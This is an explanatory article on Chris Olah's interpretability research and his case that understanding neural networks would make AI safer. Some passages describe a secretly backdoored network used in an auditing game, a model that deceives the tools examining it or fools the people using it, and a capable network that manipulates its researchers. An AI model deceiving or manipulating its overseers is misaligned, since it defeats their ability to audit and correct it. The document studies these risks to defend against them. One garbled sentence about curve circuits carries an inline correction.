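# Chris Olah on mechanistic interpretability as a path to AI safety

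## Olah's work from his first essays to circuits

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He works on mechanistic interpretability, which seeks to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by identifying its internal parts and how they interact. Engineers train a neural network on examples instead of writing its rules, so they may not know how it tells apart, for example, a hundred breeds of dog. Since the late 2010s, Olah has argued that people can find out how neural networks do such things, and that this knowledge would make advanced AI safer. Many researchers doubt one or both claims.

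Olah first drew readers with essays on his site, colah.github.io. He then worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and on OpenAI's Clarity team, and has been at Anthropic since 2021. Almost all of his research from 2017 onward is joint work, and several of the papers include notes on who contributed what.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and the neuron is its basic computing unit. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not:

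a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and a is the neuron's activation. Some networks use a slightly different final step. Inputs with positive weights excite the neuron, and those with negative weights inhibit it. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. In an image classifier, the first layer works on pixels and the last produces a score for each label, such as "beagle". Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the scores are right, so nobody decides in advance what a neuron in the middle will respond to.

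A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the property. More generally, researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed weighted sum of neuron activations in one layer, such as 0.8 times the first neuron plus 0.6 times the second. A circuit is a group of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation.

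### The essays and *Distill*

Olah opened *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) with the complaint that a network can work well while nobody understands how. He then turned to networks with only a few neurons per layer, because those can be drawn. If a layer has two neurons, every input becomes a point on a plane, and each layer stretches, shifts and bends that plane. The network succeeds if its last layer can separate two classes of input with a straight line. If one class fills a disc and the other forms a ring around it, no amount of bending within the plane gets the disc out of the ring. Olah proved that the network then needs a layer with at least three neurons, however many layers it has.

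*Understanding LSTM Networks* (2015) explains recurrent networks, which read a sequence and have loops that let information persist. Olah drew the loop unrolled, as a row of copies of one network, each passing a message to the next. He then went operation by operation through one copy of a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a widely used kind of recurrent network. One step multiplies each entry in the memory by a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of it to keep. Another writes new entries, and a third sets what the network outputs. He suggested, as an example, that the memory might hold the gender of a sentence's subject so that the network can choose the right pronoun. This was a guess about what a network might store, and his later research tried to replace such guesses with measurements.

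In a 2025 comment on the online post *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), Olah wrote that he had made little progress with topology after a decade of trying, and that he had done better by treating concepts as directions and looking for circuits that connect them.

Olah also wrote about why explanation matters in *Research Debt* (2017), which Shan Carter illustrated. He compared badly explained research to the shortcuts programmers take that make later work harder. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it, so a poor explanation takes more effort overall than it saves. He estimated that saving each reader of one of his average posts one second would save about 30 hours in total. He also wrote that researchers who cannot explain an idea well often do not understand it as well as they could.

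In response, Olah helped to found *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. Its editors objected that researchers who made interactive diagrams and other unusual work got little credit unless they wrote "proxy papers" about it (Distill). Most of the vision research described below appeared in the journal.

### Making a picture of what excites a neuron

One way to find out what a neuron in the middle of a network responds to is to run many photographs through the network and collect the ones that activate it most. But photographs contain many things at once. If the top images all show dogs on grass, the neuron may be responding to the dogs or the grass.

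Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described an alternative in *Feature Visualization* (2017). A program starts with an image of random noise and calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the neuron's activation. It adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats. Patterns emerge because they activate the neuron, so the method separates what causes the activation from what merely appears alongside those causes.

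Optimising an image without other constraints produces fine-grained static that excites the neuron strongly but shows nothing recognisable. Researchers suppress the static by penalising it directly, or by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step so that only robust patterns survive. They can also use a second, learned model to steer the image towards natural photographs. This produces the most realistic pictures, but researchers can't tell which parts came from the network under study.

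A single image can still mislead. One neuron's image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When Olah and his co-authors generated several different images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

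By 2020 the Clarity team had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, drew three general claims from it:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
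3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The team called this universality.

"Zoom In" labels all three of its claims speculative. It models them on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of those survive, but the third, that cells form like crystals, was badly wrong. The paper argues that strong claims are worth stating even if some may prove false.

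Olah and colleagues supported the second claim with examples. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then merges them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. This kind of account can be tested, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They had much less evidence for universality, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, recur in several vision models. If universality is false, circuits research is still possible but takes far more work, because findings about one model may not carry over to the next.

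### The case for curve detectors

The first claim was the most contested. Some researchers took it for granted that neurons were meaningful, while others suspected that an apparent "ear detector" was responding to a texture that goes along with ears. The team tested the claim on curves because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect, and because they are easy to draw. In one early layer of InceptionV1, the team found ten neurons that seemed to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. They offered seven kinds of evidence, four from the neurons' behaviour and three from the connections between neurons. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) reported the behavioural tests in detail in *Curve Detectors*.

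Feature visualization came first. It produced curves every time, even when the researchers pushed the program towards varied images.

Nick Cammarata next sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a curve at one neuron's preferred orientation. His labels matched the activations well where the neuron fired strongly. But strong firing is rare, and he had marked many images with weak activations as containing no curve. Closer analysis showed that he had missed faint curves in some of them. When the team weighted each activation by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, which is plausible but leaves this the weakest part of their case.

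Computer-drawn curves gave a cleaner result. The best of them raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect. The test also revealed a weakness, since barely visible changes to a drawing could move the activation by several standard deviations.

In the fourth test, the team rotated photographs that activated one neuron. As that neuron's activation fell, the neuron with the neighbouring orientation became more active. Together, the ten neurons covered the circle of orientations, with some gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton found more curve detectors in the model that fill gaps of this kind. These detectors are features spread over several neurons.

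The wiring arguments begin with the weights that feed the curve detectors. A full curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before, through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. The positive weights in that grid lie along a curve, so the neuron fires when small curve segments line up, each pointing the right way for its position. Segments pointing the opposite way inhibit it. The curve detectors in turn feed neurons in later layers that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect if they do detect curves.

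The last argument seems to me-free observers the hardest to explain away.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "The last argument is the hardest to explain away."]

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Olah and their co-authors built curve detectors without any training by setting every weight by hand, following their account of the algorithm. They showed that these artificial neurons respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, across a range of sizes and orientations, so the account is probably mostly right. It is still incomplete, because the trained neurons also have many small weights that the team could not explain, and they may in rare cases respond to something other than curves. The team had expected to spend a week on the ten neurons but spent months.

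### From images to language

At Anthropic, Olah and his colleagues applied the approach to transformers, the networks behind current language models, in a series of articles called the Transformer Circuits Thread. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Attention heads copy information from one position to another. Layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, sit between the layers of attention heads and work on each position separately.

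*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) starts with toy models that have no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. With no attention layers, a model can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one layer, it can also use individual earlier tokens. With two layers, attention heads in the second can use the output of heads in the first, and the team found pairs of heads that continue repeated patterns this way. They named the second head in each pair an induction head. According to the paper's contribution note, Olah discovered induction heads and led the project, and Nelson Elhage created the toy models.

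Take the text "A B C A", where the model should predict "B".

| Position | Token | Previous token, copied in by the first head | Does it match the current token, A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 (current) | A | C | no |

The first head, in layer one, copies into each position the identity of the token before it. Position 2 now carries both "B" and the information that "A" came just before it. In layer two, the induction head computes a list of numbers called the query from the current token, and another called the key from each position. The key comes from the copied information, so it reflects the token one step back. The head multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a high score where the two match, in this case at position 2. The head then copies the token at that position, "B", and raises the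 probability that "B" comes next. Similarly, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat".

A lookup table of common word pairs could produce the same answer on ordinary text. To rule that out, Elhage and colleagues tested the model on a repeating sequence of random tokens, where word-pair statistics could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They later found a software bug behind one diagram. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that looks back over several tokens, so the two-head account is a slight simplification.

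In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads appeared in a narrow window early in training, and in that same window the models abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small attention-only models, switching heads off gave strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability. For large models, they said, the evidence that induction heads account for most of it was only correlational.

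### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The toy models left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues had found few neurons in these layers that they could interpret.

The vision work had already run into the same problem. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and feature visualization shows whiskers and shiny bonnets with no shared element. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They make it much harder to read circuits from weights, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. The team suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, a hypothesis known as superposition.

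The problem of neurons with several meanings is worse in language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to remove it by changing the formula that turns a neuron's inputs into its activation. In blinded tests, the share of MLP neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, though by less in the largest models. They also found signs that the change had made some other features harder to see. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features extracted by a separate network, a sparse autoencoder. A circuit may therefore involve few neurons even where each has several meanings.

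## Why Olah thinks understanding networks would make AI safer

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave the fullest early account of Olah's reasons in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he wrote after a long discussion with Olah. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. Olah added that the ideas came more from a community around *Distill* than from him, and that not everyone in it shared his views on safety.

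Olah told Hubinger that understanding networks could help in four ways. In his order of importance, people could audit models before using them, design them deliberately, give them feedback on how they reach their answers, and use them as "microscopes". All four depend on his belief, which sets him apart from many safety researchers, that people can understand a network almost completely. He compared the task to turning a compiled program back into source code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be readable and faithful to the network.

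### Auditing, design and feedback

Auditing a model's internals could catch dangers that testing misses. Olah told Rob Wiblin in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), a podcast interview, that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. A model might also pass every test for the wrong reasons, perhaps because good behaviour happens to earn it a reward. If a model's reasons show up in its features and circuits, and examiners can read them, the examiners can spot a dangerous model before release, discard it and train another. Hubinger called this a mulligan, a golfer's word for a free second shot. He said the method's main limit is that it may fail if the model is actively trying to deceive the examiners' tools.

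Olah's team at OpenAI practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The aim was to find problems reliably rather than by chance. Researchers have since played similar games with language models.

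Interpretability could also improve safety earlier, by helping researchers design models deliberately. Machine learning researchers mostly improve models by trying many changes and keeping whatever raises the score. Olah argues that people who know why a design works can also foresee when it will fail, and that interpretability could give them this knowledge. If so, models built with it should surprise people less often. In his bridge analogy, people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about when someone proposes a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when it is missing.

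Olah also wanted to change the norms of the field. Researchers choose work that helps their careers, and hiring committees in machine learning reward papers that set new records on benchmarks. While that is true, few people will spend years finding out how existing models work. Olah hoped *Distill* would help by giving such work the standing of a journal publication.

He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to study circuits and pathways that nobody designed. He thought the work would suit researchers who could not afford to train the largest models.

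Feedback on process would use interpretability during training. Developers normally reward a model for its outputs, so good answers earn the same reward whether the reasons behind them are good or bad. If people could see the reasons, they could reward those too, much as teachers ask students to show their work. An earlier *Distill* article by Olah and his co-authors warned that a model trained to look right in an interface may learn to fool the people using it. This danger also makes auditing less reliable, because once developers use a tool to train a model, a clean result from that tool is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

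### Microscope AI

With microscope AI, researchers would train a network to predict a large body of data, then use interpretability tools to read what it had learned. People would decide what to do with that knowledge, whereas most plans for advanced AI involve agents, which are systems that act in the world. Olah illustrated the idea with Google Translate. Instead of giving users translations, a microscope would give them what the network had learned about languages in order to translate.

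The argument has three premises: networks that predict data well learn true things that people do not know, interpretability tools can extract those things, and a network that takes no actions is less dangerous than an agent. If all three hold, people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI at lower risk. Olah credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with deeply influencing the idea and Nick Cammarata with coining the term.

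Olah never thought this was the most likely path. He agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he was mostly counting on the other routes. Two years later he told Wiblin that a microscope would be harder to build than an agent, but he found the idea "really beautiful" because it would help people understand the world better themselves.

Commenters on Hubinger's post raised a different problem, that training the microscope could itself be unsafe. A network counts as a microscope because of how people use it after training, which doesn't show that the training was safe. Reinforcement learning, in which a network acts and receives rewards, produces an agent even if nobody lets it act afterwards. Olah agreed that such agents raise many more concerns about accidents than networks trained only on data.

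Prediction may not be entirely safe either. One commenter argued that a microscope is safe only if the network does not model the effects of its own outputs, because a network that does could manipulate people. The commenter thought it was an open question whether any training method guarantees this. Another warned that a very capable network might manipulate the researchers who study its weights. Developers could keep the network from learning about the world, but then they could not use it to find out what causes Alzheimer's disease. Hubinger thought learning from data seemed much safer than reinforcement learning but granted that concerns remained. The objection is sound, because using a network only as a microscope removes the risks of letting it act but not the risks of training it.

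### From confused to alien abstractions

Even if interpretability works on today's models, it might stop working on stronger ones. Olah answered this worry with a graph of models' interpretability against their capability. Very simple models, such as those that fit a straight line to data, are easy to understand. Interpretability then falls because, Olah thought, models of middling strength can't represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As models get stronger, their concepts become crisper, and interpretability rises again until about human level. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, and so harder for people to understand.

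If the curve is right, interpretability should get easier as models approach human ability, when safety researchers will need it most, and harder again not far beyond that. Hubinger thought the final drop might reflect the limits of human examiners, and that examiners with AI assistance might avoid it. A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, would fall on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but he supposed that it had abstractions no human player has, and hoped that people could still learn them with enough effort.

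The evidence for the curve was thin. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 has clearer concepts than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier. Language models are far more capable than either, but were later found to have fewer neurons with a single clear meaning. This is evidence against the curve if models are interpreted one neuron at a time, but it is weaker evidence if the concepts are clear and share neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

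### Does understanding also speed up AI?

People who understand a model can also improve it, so interpretability might bring dangerous AI sooner. Hubinger wrote that it probably does speed up capabilities, and that Olah agreed but expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. Olah's reasoning depended on whether deliberate design could beat automated trial and error. If it could, he thought, AI would advance faster, but the field would also adopt a way of working that makes models safer. Otherwise, interpretability would speed up AI very little, and researchers could still use it to audit models.

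In the comments, Olah gave the example of a cluster of neurons his team had found in InceptionV1 that detect three-dimensional curvature. The finding suggested that adding neurons there might help the model. Other researchers had added layers and tried a dozen other changes without any such insight, and got much better results. Olah concluded that interpretability had a long way to go before it could compete with that approach, and would help with safety first. But he reported that when he asked leading machine learning researchers what would make them care about interpretability, almost all wanted it to help them improve their models. So the field would grow fastest when it began to advance capabilities.

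Hubinger replied that some of the many possible paths to AGI are easier to make safe than others, and that interpretability opens up safer ones. He argued that it would be good news even if one of these were also the shortest, because developers who ignore safety and take the fastest path would then end up on a safer one. A commenter objected that partial understanding could be worse than none, since it might be enough to build a powerful system but not to make it safe. Neither Olah's reasoning nor Hubinger's rules this out, and Olah's example shows only that interpretability was not speeding up AI much in 2019.

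### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Olah and colleagues, 2022) set out a more ambitious version of the auditing argument, which the team at Anthropic called "enumerative safety". According to the paper's contribution note, Nelson Elhage recognised the idea's potential importance, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, developed it further.

The argument starts from a gap between what tests measure and what people want to know. Tests estimate an average over inputs x drawn from some distribution D, whereas a safety claim such as "this model will never manipulate us" covers every input:

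- Tests: the average of harm(x), for x drawn from D, is close to 0.
- Safety claim: harm(x) = 0 for every possible x.

The difference matters when failures are rare. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of catching it.

A complete list of a model's features might help examiners find dangers that would appear only on untested inputs. Training fixes a model's weights, and on the superposition hypothesis those weights determine which features the model can represent. An untested input may combine the features in a new way, but it cannot activate a feature the model does not have. Examiners with the whole list could therefore check for dangerous features once, without trying every input. The list would also help them find dangers nobody had thought of, because it would include features they had not known to look for.

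According to a footnote in the paper, however, finding a "deception" feature would not prove that a model deceives anyone, because a model that knows about the world has to represent bad behaviour, just as a novelist has to understand murder. After listing a model's features, examiners would also have to trace its circuits to show, for example, that no deception feature takes part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its users.

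The argument makes several assumptions:

1. The model's activations break down into features, with nothing important left over.
2. The list is complete. Researchers find features by studying activations on sample data, so they will miss any feature that the sample never activates. Rare features are probably common: several of the paper's authors noted that language models know of them, although they presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.
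3. Examiners can tell what each feature represents and which circuits use it.
4. The dangerous behaviour runs through features that examiners can recognise. A model that does harm by mistake may have no such feature.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) called this line of research a "north star" with a significant chance of not working. He thought it would need solutions to superposition and scale. He also limited the goal to "deliberate" failures, though he admitted it was very unclear how to define them.

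In the essay, Olah also explains why he starts with small parts even though the questions that matter are about whole models. Researchers who look for a particular concept can easily conclude that a network represents it when it does not. Suppose that one layer of an image classifier has features for snouts, fur and eyes, but none for dog heads. A simple classifier trained on that layer's activations can still detect dog heads, because the other features predict them so well. Someone looking for deception in a language model could make the same mistake. Olah hoped that researchers could check such findings against well-understood circuits.

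To make large networks manageable to analyze, Olah was counting on finding some order among their features. In vision models, many features come in families, such as curve detectors that differ only in orientation, and a person who understands one member largely understands the rest. Features might also cluster into regions, as functions do in a brain. If this wasn't enough, AI systems could do much of the analysis, and Olah thought there was a significant chance that they would have to. He worried that people would then be relying on AI to assess whether AI is safe, and that interpretability might fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

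Olah's case for interpretability depends only partly on a complete list. In the 2021 interview, he described fallbacks in case researchers never fully understood a powerful model. They might understand one part well enough to tell whether the model is being manipulative at a given moment. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time. Even a method too weak to establish that the final system is safe could show how common safety problems become as models grow more powerful. These goals are easier to reach, but achieving them would not justify claiming that a model will *never* do something.

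### How hard is AI safety?

Olah has said that nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, and the importance of interpretability depends on how hard it is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already mostly good enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, very advanced AI can't be made safe, so nobody should build it. The company said that interpretability looked like its most promising approach in "medium-hard" scenarios, towards the difficult end of the intermediate range.

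In a comment on the post, Olah wrote that opinion within Anthropic averaged out to roughly equal weight on each possibility, because there was almost no evidence either way. He said that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying". Olah has also drawn this uncertainty as a graph of how hard the problem might be, with the steam engine marking one of the easier levels. According to *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a LessWrong post, that level of difficulty probably means that current training and testing methods, or others no harder to develop, would keep working even as AI advances far beyond human ability.

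Olah thought interpretability would help developers build safe systems in medium-hard scenarios, and in pessimistic ones would help persuade them not to build the systems at all. Pessimistic scenarios are dangerous partly because they may look like optimistic ones until it is too late, with easy safety methods seeming to work and then failing abruptly. Interpretability might reveal the difference and give the world convincing evidence that it should stop. Olah called interpretability a "high-risk, high-reward bet" that might well not succeed in time.

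Another commenter objected that preparing for every scenario at once overlooks a conflict between them. Anthropic builds ever larger models partly to study them, which is reasonable if safety turns out to be easy but reckless if it turns out to be nearly impossible. Giving the scenarios equal weight does not resolve this conflict.

### The Vatican address

Olah made a broader case on 25 May 2026, when he spoke to an audience of clergy at the Vatican launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or formal letter on Church teaching. In 2019 he had hoped that machine learning would become more like bridge-building, but in *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026) he said that it had not. Engineers understand a bridge or an aeroplane because they designed it, he said, but AI models are "grown" and remain partly mysterious even to the people who train them.

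He also said that every leading AI laboratory, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named commercial and geopolitical pressure, the race to stay at the forefront of research, pride, and ambition. The Next Web reported in *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* (2026) that Anthropic was in talks at the time to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. Olah said laboratories need informed critics who do not share their incentives, and the encyclical likewise calls for independent checks on technology companies. This matters for his argument for auditing, because an audit is less reassuring if only the company selling the model can carry it out.

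Olah then described what his team had found inside models, including evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A state functionally mirrors fear if it plays a similar role in the model, whether or not the model feels anything. Olah said he did not know what the findings meant.

There is real but limited evidence that language models can introspect. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) added the activation pattern for a concept to the activations of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Under the most favourable settings, the best of them detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models, which could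 often tell that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple.

Olah asked the Church to keep an open mind about the nature of AI models, but Pope Leo XIV writes in his encyclical that AI systems have no experiences and "do not feel joy or pain" (quoted in The Decoder, *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, Anthropic co-founder says AI*, 2026).

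## Can a network be broken into parts that people understand?

Olah's proposed uses for interpretability all depend on finding units inside a network that people can understand. Single neurons were the obvious candidates until he and his colleagues found that many respond to unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network still has clean features but spreads them across shared neurons, so researchers need a way to separate them.

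### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition can happen at all by training networks small enough to understand completely. Each toy network takes a list x of feature strengths, squeezes it into a shorter list, and tries to restore the original:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network multiplies x by the weights W to get the shorter list, then multiplies that list by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, to expand it again. It then adds a list of constants, b, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature.

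The team gave a network of this kind five features and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were often active together, the network stored the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

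To see how five features can fit, suppose each arrow has a squared length of 1.447 and each constant is −0.447. A feature active at strength 1 contributes 1.447 to its own output, 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447 to each neighbour's output, and 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171 to each of the other two outputs.

| Feature | Output if only 1 is active | Output if 1 and 3 are active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 − 0.447 = 1 | 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 |
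| 2 | 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 | 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447 |
| 3 | −1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 | 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 |
| 4 | −1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 | 0.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 |
| 5 | 0.447 − 0.447 = 0 | 0.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 < 0, so 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, because the constant cancels what leaks into its neighbours. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, both come back as zero, and feature 2, which was absent, appears at 0.447. Two neighbouring features distort each other less, and both come back too strong, at 1.447.

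Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the five features is active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on 81% of inputs. If each is active one time in ten, this happens on 8% of inputs, and at one time in a hundred it happens on about 0.1%. Most of the concepts a language model represents are absent from any given sentence, so superposition should be worthwhile there. Real layers also have far more dimensions than a plane. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

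Elhage and colleagues also got toy networks to compute absolute values on features in superposition, and suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. They warned that it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition, because they can arise in other ways. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three, including rotation. If a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie at 45° to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron.

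### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the right diagnosis, the remedy is to find the directions the network is using. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to do this. They run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations at one layer. For each recorded list of activations, a, the autoencoder does two things:

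- Encoder: f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)
- Decoder: â = W₂f + b₂

The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list, f, with one entry for each feature it has learned. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions of whichever features are active, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all the weights to make this total, called the loss, as small as possible:

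loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from thousands of weak features, while too large a penalty would make it leave most things out. A moderate penalty makes it describe each input with a few features from a long list, which is how the activations should break down if the superposition hypothesis is correct. Researchers or a language model then read the texts that activate each feature most, and the feature is given a label.

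Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic first reported at length on breaking a network into understandable parts in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They trained autoencoders with between 512 and about 131,000 features on a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoder they studied most closely had 4,096 features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One author rated how interpretable a sample of features and neurons was, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

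But replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction lost about a fifth of what the MLP layer contributed to the model's predictions. Features also split when the team trained larger autoencoders. A single base64 feature became three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The number of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's size, which complicates any attempt to list them all.

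*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Autoencoders are trained to produce tidy descriptions, which the model itself may not use, so the team tested whether the feature affected Claude's behaviour. Claude normally says that it has no physical form. When the team held the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked Claude about its physical form, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

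The test shows that the direction influences what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength, since the feature would never be so strong in normal use.

The team reported that the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variation in activations unexplained. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could name every London borough, yet the team found features for only about 60% of them. They thought finding all the features with these methods would probably take far more computing power than training Claude had.

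Labels can also mislead. In the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner compared two features that both responded to the word "green" in similar texts. When they asked a model the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered for the colour codes that web pages use. The researchers then made ten groups of lookalike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one in each group that would change the model's answer. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Adding the features that each one feeds into improved the score to 0.381. A feature's connections therefore provide information about its function beyond what the texts show, as Olah had argued of neurons in the vision work.

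### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't show how they work together. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding out how they do, and its companion, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Olah co-authored both.

The method uses a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the layer's computation. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. To build an attribution graph, the researchers go through these steps:

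1. They run one prompt through the model and record which transcoder features are active.
2. They replace the MLP layers with those features. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong, they add an error term, so that the final output still matches the model's exactly.
3. They hold fixed where each attention head looks. Between any two features there is now only multiplication and addition, so the influence of one on another is its activation times the weight that connects them.
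4. They delete the features and connections that contribute little to the output, then group similar features by hand.
5. They suppress or swap features in the original model to check that its answers change as the graph predicts.

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the probability of "Austin". A weaker link runs directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude had evidently identified the state as a step toward naming the capital, which nobody could have known from the answer alone.

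Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only part of the mechanism. Error terms stand for unexplained computation, and because step 3 fixes the attention heads, a graph can't show why a head attended to particular tokens. The transcoders also only loosely approximate the original model. Without error terms to correct it, the best one the team evaluated in detail matched the original model's next-token prediction about half the time.

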